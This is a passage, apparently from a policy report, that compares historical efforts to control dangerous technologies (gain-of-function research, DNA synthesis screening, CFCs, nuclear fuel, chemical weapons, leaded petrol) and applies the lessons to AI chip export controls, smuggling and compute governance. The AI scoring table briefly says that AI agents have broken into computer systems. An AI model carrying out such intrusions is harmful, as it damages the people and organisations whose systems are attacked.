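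Scientists who oppose the 2026 policy mostly accept that laboratories need oversight. The American Society for Microbiology supports what it calls a robust process, but ASM (2026) argues that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties high, and its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work unclear. The society expects the policy to stop research the country needs against future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that doctors can't prevent infections from pathogens that scientists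 have stopped studying.

The policy's wording supports the complaint that it is ambiguous. It requires a risk-reduction plan for potentially dangerous work that an agency wants to fund, yet its definition of such a plan excludes plans for allowing that work. A footnote also calls for reviewers to weigh the value of new medicines against the harm, but the ban makes no exception for valuable research. Even Lipsitch, who wants strict control, says in the Chinese article that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. In the same article Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, accuses the government of trying to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease.

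Better buildings and training would make accidents less likely with any pathogen, without stopping any research. They would protect less well against a virus that could start a pandemic after a single mistake. Lipsitch has long argued that safer methods could supply most of the knowledge that the riskiest flu experiments offer. If he is right, a narrow ban on those experiments would sacrifice little knowledge. That argument for a ban doesn't extend to the tuberculosis projects, where the worst accident would probably be a small outbreak.

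### Where restricted research goes

A ban on federal funding reduces the total danger only if the work does not simply continue somewhere worse. Let m be the share of the restricted work that moves elsewhere, and r the danger of the new place compared with the old. The danger falls if

m × r < 1

In the invented wheat example, the ban did not reduce the danger once half the work had moved to laboratories twice as dangerous. If only a tenth of the work moves, the new laboratories could be nine times as dangerous and a ban would still reduce the danger slightly. People who cite displacement as a reason not to act therefore need to show that much of the work moves, or that it moves to far more dangerous laboratories.

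There seems to be little direct evidence on either number. The 2014 pause cut off American money for three years while funders elsewhere were free to continue, but after the exemptions it stopped only eleven projects, too few to reveal a trend in where scientists do such work. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 make a larger sample, but many of them would probably never have endangered anyone, so the number displaced or abandoned would be a poor guide to what happened to the riskiest work.

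At least one case shows that other money is available. In 2022 scientists at Boston University announced that they had combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. NIH, which had supported related work, asked why nobody had consulted it, and the university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself. This showed how easily a project can fall outside a rule tied to grants, though it was not displacement, because no ban had driven the work to another funder.

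Gain-of-function work is harder to move than the stem-cell research that private funders and some states took over, because it needs expensive high-containment laboratories and scientists with rare skills. Most of those scientists in the United States also depend on federal grants for their other work, so a private donor would have to offer a great deal to make them risk losing those grants for five years. But American funding rules do not bind another government that has its own laboratories and a military or scientific reason to continue, just as NIH's guidelines did not bind the Soviet weapons programme.

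The 2026 policy ends American funding for research in countries of concern and restricts it in countries with weak oversight. The United States will no longer pay for risky experiments in laboratories it cannot check, but it will also lose the influence and information that came with the grants. A foreign laboratory that depended on American money may stop the work, but if its own government takes over the funding, the work will continue with fewer outsiders watching.

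The requirement that universities report risky projects they run with non-federal money may eventually produce better evidence. A rise in these reports as federal projects closed would suggest that research was moving to other funding. However, agencies will treat the details as confidential business information, and the reports will not cover laboratories abroad or companies that take no federal money.

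### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Funding restrictions act at the research stage. A control one stage later acts on an input, the synthetic DNA that many biologists now order from companies. Before shipping an order, a company can compare its sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Scientists with a legitimate purpose can still get the DNA they need, so this control should block less research than a ban.

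*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote screening software in the following years, and companies used it voluntarily. In 2024 the White House required scientists with federal research funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. The president's order of May 2025 also called for revising or replacing this framework.

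The new version appeared on 5 November 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the organisations that do the screening, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, and scientists with federal life-science funding will have to use those suppliers. Approved suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders to the government and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

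These duties take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last begins in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, adds that NIST has received no matching money for the task. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The requirement still depends on federal funding, and no federal law requires every American supplier to screen every customer. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for all companies selling to American customers, with audits and tests. A House bill on DNA synthesis security went to committee on 31 August,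 according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

The proposal has unusual support from companies it would regulate. In June 2026, companies that make synthetic DNA and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories warned that AI may weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from making biological weapons. Companies that already screen also have a commercial reason to sign, because a law would impose the same costs on their competitors.

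Nobody has published a good measure of what share of the market is now covered by screening. The industry's main association has long estimated that its members, who promise to screen, account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes, but that figure doesn't measure how well they screen. When outside researchers placed orders that should have raised questions, some companies filled them. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, has set goals for 2030 that give an idea of how much remains to be done. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

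They also want enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. This is sensible, but it will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether screening works. High coverage may also protect less than it seems to, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. Screening by nine in ten suppliers may only make a determined attacker search longer, although it could stop one who is less skilled or patient.

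Screening may spread more easily than a ban on research. A company that sells to federally funded scientists may find it simplest to screen all its customers, and foreign companies that want American business would have the same incentive. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could extend the practice abroad without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. A research ban creates no similar incentive, since a foreign laboratory wouldn't gain American customers by giving up an experiment.

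The two controls also guard against different dangers. Screening is meant to stop people from getting DNA they should not have. It does not prevent accidents in licensed laboratories that order the same DNA for approved work, which are the main fear behind the funding rules. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but says people have other ways to alter a pathogen. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help against a pandemic whether it began in a laboratory or in nature.

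## Which features went with success across the cases

Of the four attempts at control, the one on CFCs had the best results. Governments ended nearly all production, and scientists can measure the effect in the atmosphere. Biologists kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium, and NIH later loosened its rules as evidence came in, but there was probably little danger to avert. Nuclear controls have had mixed results, since far fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared, but some built it despite the controls. Control of gain-of-function research has the weakest record so far, because American policy keeps changing and nobody knows whether it has reduced the danger.

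Ten features might explain these differences. In the table, "yes" means the feature favoured control, and "disputed" means an informed person could reasonably give a different score.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear fuel cycle | CFCs | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choke point | No (disputed): ordinary laboratories could do the work | Yes (disputed): every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but centrifuges have made enrichment easier to hide | Yes: the gases came only from chemical factories | Partly: the riskiest work needs rare skills and laboratories, but many firms sell DNA |
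| Few actors | Yes: the field was small and its leaders knew one another | Yes: few countries could export the hardest equipment | Yes: five companies made all American CFCs | Partly (disputed): few laboratories do the riskiest work, but the 2026 policy covers many more |
| Easy detection | Partly: nobody inspected, but scientists gained little from work they could not publish | Partly: inspectors can count declared material but have missed secret plants | Yes: anyone can sample the air | No: from outside, the work looks like ordinary virology |
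| Agreement on how harm arises | No: experts doubted that the feared infections could happen | Yes: Hiroshima left no doubt | Partly: scientists still disagreed when governments signed the treaty | Partly: everyone accepts that a virus can escape, but estimates of the risk differ more than a millionfold |
| Available substitutes | Yes: weakened bacteria let most experiments continue | Partly: countries can import reactor fuel and rely on allies, but some trust neither | Yes (disputed): spray makers had cheap ones, but other users had to wait | Partly (disputed): Lipsitch thinks safer methods would do, and opponents of the ban disagree |
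| A triggering event | No: scientists acted on a forecast | Yes: the bombs of 1945, then India's test | Yes (disputed): the ozone hole, whose cause was still uncertain | Yes: two flu papers, laboratory accidents and COVID-19 |
| Control of funding | Yes: NIH paid for much of the research | No: governments paid for their own programmes | No: companies lived on sales | Partly: federal grants matter, but other money exists |
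| Little military demand | Partly (disputed): the Soviet military wanted the technique | No: governments wanted the bomb | Yes: CFCs were not weapons | Partly (disputed): nobody knows what governments do in secret |
| Compensation for those who give something up | No: but the pause was short | Yes: civil nuclear technology and, for some, military protection | Yes: a fund for developing countries | No: laboratories bear the cost of stopping |
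| Rules that adjust to evidence | Yes: NIH relaxed them after reassuring results | Partly: inspectors gained powers after Iraq, but only where governments agreed | Yes: governments tightened the limits within three years | No (disputed): the rules changed often, but mostly after accidents or presidential orders |

Some of the disputes are about definitions. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as having physical assets that governments can control, because the work involves cell cultures or human subjects. But any competent laboratory can grow cells, so nobody could have cut off the supply as exporters can with enrichment equipment. He also rates it as having no military use at the time of Asilomar, which is hard to reconcile with the Soviet weapons programme.

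### Features that separate better from worse outcomes

If each "yes" counts as one point and each "partly" as half a point, CFCs score 8.5, the nuclear fuel cycle 6.5, recombinant DNA 5 and gain-of-function research 4. CFCs rank first and gain-of-function research last, as one would expect, but nuclear controls rank above recombinant DNA, where compliance was much better. Adding up the points gives every feature equal weight, but a government's strong desire for a bomb can outweigh several advantages at once.

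Only two features, available substitutes and rules that adjust to evidence, are fully present for both CFCs and recombinant DNA and for neither nuclear fuel nor gain-of-function research. Biologists and spray makers lost little by switching to substitutes, whereas a government that gives up nuclear weapons has to trust an ally or an inspector with its survival. Rules need to adjust because the first version is often wrong. NIH's guidelines turned out too strict, and the first CFC cuts were too small.

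Some of these features may be partly results of successful control as well as causes of it. Chemical companies developed many CFC substitutes only because they expected limits. Rules are also easier to revise when the people they bind already want them to work, so flexible rules may partly result from success.

Choke points, control of funding and small numbers of actors each let somebody stop the activity. No one of these features separates the more successful cases from the less successful ones, but they may be different ways of meeting the same need. NIH controlled no scarce material, but it could halt experiments because it paid for them. Governments had never funded CFC factories, but they could close them because there were only a handful. Gain-of-function research has all three features only partly, so nobody can reliably stop it everywhere. Nuclear material has a real choke point,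 but controlling it was not enough, most likely because of military demand.

Triggering events seem to matter less than people often suppose. Biologists stopped their recombinant DNA experiments without one, while gain-of-function research has had several and still has no settled policy. Such events may also prompt people to act without directing them to the right target. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, lists events that activists used to win new policies, including some that had little to do with the technology in question. Mad cow disease and Dolly, the cloned sheep, had no direct connection with genetically modified crops, but opposition to those crops rose sharply in many European countries soon afterwards.

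### Whether position in the chain adds anything

The main control in all four cases was upstream, so its position cannot explain why they ended differently. CFCs had the best result even though they were the only one of the four technologies that governments controlled late, so early control did not guarantee the best result either.

The fairest comparison of upstream and downstream control is within the CFC case, between the later limits on production and the American ban on sprays. The production limits achieved much more, partly because many more countries took part and the danger had become more urgent, but largely because every use depended on a few factories. The table already counts this as two features, a choke point and a small number of actors. Apart from those features, nothing in these cases suggests that acting upstream is an advantage. Upstream control is often better because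 makers are often fewer than users, and it loses that advantage when anyone can make the product.

The table omits the danger of an irreversible release. That danger makes an upstream control more valuable but no more likely to succeed.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes how limits on deploying a technology can also hold back its development. Nuclear power stations seem to have become cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced building, so engineers had fewer chances to experiment with designs and learn to build cheaply and safely. Something similar could happen with any technology whose makers learn from customers, though it would matter much less for one they can perfect in a laboratory.

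### A test on chemical weapons

A pattern drawn from four cases needs testing on others. Chemical weapons are a useful test because governments banned their use first and their production much later.

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol not to use it in war. They could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to use it if they were attacked with it first. Judged by the ten features, the protocol looks weak. It did follow a disaster, and people understood the harm. But chlorine has many peaceful uses, many countries had a chemical industry, and inspectors had no right to enter factories. The protocol also offered no compensation and had no means of revising its rules. Someone relying on the pattern would have expected it to fail often.

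The Geneva Protocol did not stop Italy from using gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan from using it in China, or Iraq from using it against Iran in the 1980s. But in the Second World War the main powers in Europe hardly used gas on one another's armies, although they had large stocks and Germany murdered civilians with gas in its camps. The usual explanation is that each side feared the other would retaliate, which Ethiopia and China could not do. Fear of retaliation is not among the ten features, so the pattern leaves out the main reason for the protocol's greatest success.

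The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, banned production and possession too. It gave inspectors access to military sites and chemical plants, restricted trade with non-members in some chemicals, and let members update its lists of controlled substances. Russia received foreign money to help destroy its stocks. By then the major powers also had less use for gas, because they had nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones. The result was better, as one would expect from the pattern. By 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, some 72,000 tonnes. But Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and chlorine remains too useful to ban.

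As with CFCs, control moved from use to production and results improved. But inspection also improved and military demand fell at about the same time, so the case is poor evidence that moving control was enough to improve results.

Evidence from a wider range of treaties also suggests that substitutes matter. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Britain could give up biological weapons partly because its analysts thought they would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The United States accepted treaty limits on missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, then withdrew once such defences began to look workable. The paper's finding suggests that a decisive new weapon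 would be hard to ban. It is also hard to refute, because after any successful ban one can argue that the weapon was not very useful or was replaceable.

### A test on leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a harder test of the pattern, and fits it poorly. Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, helped introduce tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s as a petrol additive to make engines run better. In 1924 several refinery workers went violently insane and died from exposure to the concentrated form. The historian Kovarik writes in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that the public-health scientists Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson warned that widespread use would be a catastrophic mistake. The US Public Health Service held a conference on the question in 1925, and some American cities and states banned the fuel.

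Most of the conditions for controlling leaded petrol seemed to be in place in 1925. General Motors and Standard Oil jointly owned the company that sold the additive, and DuPont was the largest manufacturer. Chemists could test petrol for lead. Other ways of improving fuel existed, and armies had little stake in what civilian cars burned. The deaths were a triggering event. Leaded petrol therefore scores at least 6, higher than recombinant DNA in 1974, but by the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained lead.

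*Ethyl lead gas history* blames the companies for much of the delay. Executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative, and industry paid sympathetic scientists who became the main authorities on whether lead was harmful. Fifty years passed before independent research, courts and regulators had any influence. A small number of producers is easier for a determined government to control, but can also organise against control more easily, and in this case the producers had money to influence the evidence.

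By the 1970s car makers were fitting catalytic converters to clean up exhaust, and lead ruins them. Type Investigations (2000) gives this as one reason for the American phase-out of leaded fuel, along with lead's effects on health. A warning about poison had not been enough to end the use of leaded fuel, but the commercial need for unleaded fuel helped to do so. Americans' average blood lead level later fell by more than 75%.

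Poorer countries took longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes how the campaign gave technical help, invested in refineries and overcame resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that the global phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The help with refineries resembles the fund for CFCs, and both suggest that compensation matters most when a control must spread from rich countries to poor ones.

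Leaded petrol shows that the ten features describe whether people could control a technology, but not whether anyone with authority will try. Adding two more features, independent evidence and a government willing to overrule the makers, would make the pattern fit all six cases, but only because those features were chosen after seeing where the pattern failed.

### What comparative studies found, and how they chose their cases

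Other researchers have looked for patterns in larger or different sets of cases. Several agree that small expert communities can restrain a technology in its early years. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a 2021 study shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies five conditions that made such restraint more likely:

- a risk that people could see was real;
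- the threat that government would step in;
- a small field;
- support from gatekeepers such as journals or large customers;
- support from eminent scientists.

Korzekwa found that prominent scientists could also end researchers' restraint. Climate researchers had long avoided work on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. After Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of such papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

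In Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser compare early nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph, and conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough. This does not contradict Loke, who asks when self-governance begins, not whether it is enough. Loke also found that governments usually turned the scientists' rules into official ones.

The polygraph is the most useful of their cases for judging downstream control. In the 1920s American judges began to reject polygraph results because scientists did not generally accept the method, but employers were under no such rule. By 1983 private companies and other non-federal bodies were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants. The courts had controlled one use well but left the rest of the market to grow, much as the spray-can ban left other uses of CFCs alone.

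Vermeer compares two cases within biology. The moratorium of 1974 held, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite Chinese regulations and other scientists' warnings. Some researchers had known of his plans and did not stop him. Vermeer attributes the difference to the size of the field, greater commercial interest, and the nature of the dispute. Evidence could settle the 1974 dispute over laboratory safety, but not the ethical questions that gene-edited babies also raise. This comparison is more informative than most because the results differed even though the field and the method of control were similar.

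How researchers chose their cases limits what they could find. Loke began with 20 leads, spent one or two hours on each, and scored them for private leadership, harm to third parties and involvement of technology. Seven looked similar enough to AI, but Loke dropped one for lack of information. Many of the remaining six came from biology. Loke calls the ratings "uncertain and highly subjective".

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* chose its cases by their outcome, looking for situations in which somebody could have gained from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work. This method can show that restraint happens but not what causes it, because the collection excludes technologies that had the same features and went ahead anyway. Korzekwa has a further doubt about the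 three cases the project had studied in depth: climate engineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Society stood to gain a great deal from each, but it is unclear how much any one company or government could have kept for itself, and therefore how much temptation it resisted.

Vermeer picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. That makes sense if the aim is to assess those proposals, but it favours famous cases. Aidinoff and Kaiser give no method for choosing theirs.

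*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the most systematic search, which used keywords in several databases to find 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, or cite the radical plans of 1946 to show that governments once took such ideas seriously, rather than proposing to copy nuclear institutions. These uses remain valid despite large differences between the two technologies. But Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, so the search would miss a writer who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. The 43 works also provide evidence from only one history.

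Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Loke ranks the effort by Szilard and other physicists to keep fission research secret among the two most successful cases of self-governance. Emery‑Xu and colleagues credit Szilard with persuading Louis Turner in 1940 not to publish an idea for a plutonium bomb. Grace, as summarised by Hatz, judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that Soviet physicists noticed the drop in American papers on fission, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. The effort may have both slowed Germany and alerted the Soviet Union, so whether it counts as a success depends on which country is being considered.

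### Limits of inference from history

Four cases are very few for ten features. Suppose that none of the features had anything to do with success, and that a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. A given feature would then be present in both of the better cases and absent from both of the worse ones with a probability of one in sixteen. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is

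1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

So even if the features were irrelevant, we would have an almost even chance of finding one that seemed to explain every outcome. The finding about substitutes is also fragile because CFC substitutes could reasonably be scored "partly", and then substitutes would no longer separate the successes from the failures.

The cases also aren't fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would. NIH managed both biological cases, and virologists knew about Asilomar when they announced their own pause in 2012. Midgley, General Motors and DuPont were involved in both CFCs and leaded petrol.

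The sample is skewed toward famous cases, because people remember disasters and celebrated agreements and forget controls that quietly worked or lapsed. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ban the first of its kind, although the paper had reported city and state bans in the 1920s. If journalists can lose track of a failed control that their own paper covered, researchers who find cases by brainstorming will surely miss many others.

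Not knowing what would have happened without the controls is a problem here too. The nuclear regime could score anywhere from zero to 0.8 on Helm and Sprinz's measure, so there may be no success for its features to explain.

Hindsight affects the choice of features as well as the scores. Anyone who lists triggering events today knows about the ozone hole and will include it. In 1980 the same person might have listed Molina and Rowland's warning as the trigger and wondered why it had so little effect. A fairer study would start with every technology that prompted a serious warning in some period, including forgotten ones, and have researchers who did not know the outcomes score the features. None of these comparative studies did this, and it would be difficult because nearly all experts on CFCs already know the outcome.

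Single cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. The control of CFCs refutes the claim that nobody can control a technology once it is widely used, and the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments refutes the claim that competing scientists will never stop their own experiments. Leaded petrol refutes the belief that an early warning and a handful of producers are enough for success.

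## Controlling AI through chips, data and training

AI scores lower than any of the four historical cases on the ten features used to describe them. The table uses the same scoring for AI and covers the training of the most capable models.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A choke point | Partly (disputed) | Training needs chips that few firms can make, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy |
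| Few actors | Partly | A handful of companies train the leading models, but others follow within months |
| Easy detection | Partly | Large data centres are conspicuous, but outsiders cannot see what the chips are computing |
| Agreement on how harm arises | Partly | Criminals already use AI, but experts disagree about whether people could lose control of it |
| Available substitutes | No (disputed) | Smaller or specialised models can do some of the work, but not all of it |
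| A triggering event | Partly (disputed) | AI agents have broken into computer systems, but no disaster has united governments |
| Control of funding | No | Investors and customers pay |
| Little military demand | No | Armed forces want AI for intelligence, planning and weapons |
| Compensation for those who give something up | No | No fund pays companies or countries to hold back |
| Rules that adjust to evidence | Partly | Officials can rewrite chip rules quickly, but often do so for reasons of trade |

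AI gets 3 points, compared with 4 for gain-of-function research and 8.5 for CFCs. Moving each disputed entry up one step would give AI 4.5, still less than recombinant DNA. The total is as crude for AI as for the other cases, and it depends on which part of AI somebody wants to control. For models already published, the first two entries would fall to "no". For models not yet trained, chips are the easiest input to control, so most upstream proposals start with them.

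### Why advanced chips resemble a choke point

Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe algorithms, data and compute as three inputs to AI. Compute is the processing power that chips supply. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal. Chips are objects that officials can count, and a large collection of them needs a big building and as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

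Ownership is concentrated too. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the American research group Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Since 2022, about 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Computing power is often measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

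Two shortages limit Huawei's AI chips. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Chinese factories fit only about half as many transistors into the same area. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to avoid slowing the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply that year, it would reach about 11%. The controls on machines and memory therefore seem to have worked better than those on finished chips, which smugglers can resell one server at a time.

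### American export controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, widened the restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In April 2025 the department also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it relented in July. China then restricted imports of the H20.

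In January 2026 the government relaxed the rules for a stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A seller must show that American buyers will not have to wait, that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer will keep out unauthorised users. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

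The new policy could permit the export of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a million H200s would provide more compute than Huawei's output in 2026. Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, told TIME that limited access to chips had been the main constraint on China's AI and that the rule would considerably ease that constraint. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China may not want that dependence, since its customs officers at first blocked the H200s.

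A Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know it will rent a large amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already rent to such companies on that scale have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

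The rule defines a large amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide. An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Suppose each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To reach 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks, 760 chips would need

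10²⁵ ÷ (760 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 380 days.

Chinese customers could therefore stay under the limit at one data centre and still train a model of that size in just over a year. They could not speed this up by linking several data centres, because the rule counts linked centres as one. The leading companies now use far more compute than this, so the limit would still keep these customers well behind.

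### Smuggling and chip tracking

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's compute. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

The estimate combines two methods. One adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legal channels, which total nearly 300,000 H100s, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. The methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators missed.

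One of the largest alleged cases involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspection counted about 86,000, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors make the same calculation, but here the inspector was the seller, which profits from every sale. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials began looking into the company in 2024. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

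An even larger leak came from the choke point itself, when TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the silicon pieces that do the computing) for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that together the dies match the computing power of about a million H100s, and attributes the leak to TSMC's failure to make basic checks. A single mistake can matter more than hundreds of smugglers when one manufacturer makes nearly all the chips.

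Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements by the companies, and signals from the chip. For the third, a trusted computer would send a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could use this to confirm that a chip was not in China. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler could switch the signal off, but the missing replies would alert the authorities.

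The US chip industry's trade association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knows the date can move chips before inspectors arrive. That version also gives officials up to a year to impose the tracking requirement. Even perfect tracking would reveal only a chip's location, and customers in another country could still rent and use it remotely.

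### What the controls have achieved

The restrictions have left China short of compute, but its models lag American ones by less than its hardware does. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Epoch AI finds that new capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes about 26 months (9 × log₂ 7.2), so if Chinese models lagged as far as the hardware, they would be about two years behind.

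The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are much less than two years behind the best closed models. They have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. An American government test put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Both figures may understate the gap, because developers can tune models to score well on tests.

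Several ways around the chip controls probably explain the difference. Chinese developers have rented compute abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports the analyst Aqib Zakaria's estimate that China has the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, including access to Western cloud computing. Chinese developers have also found ways to train with less compute. And they can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the original cost. Without the controls, Chinese models might be level with American ones or ahead, so the controls may still have delayed Chinese developers by months.

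Those months do not necessarily make AI safer. The controls are meant to keep America ahead of China, and they place no limit on American companies, which train the most capable models. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced developers, restricting those behind them does little to reduce it. A longer lead might help, but only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful.

### The case for a nuclear-style regime

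Controls meant to improve safety would have to bind the leaders too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that borrows from nuclear safeguards. Governments would register advanced chips, track them from the factory to the data centre, check who buys them and license large concentrations of them. The few suppliers could then refuse to sell to anyone who would not accept inspection.

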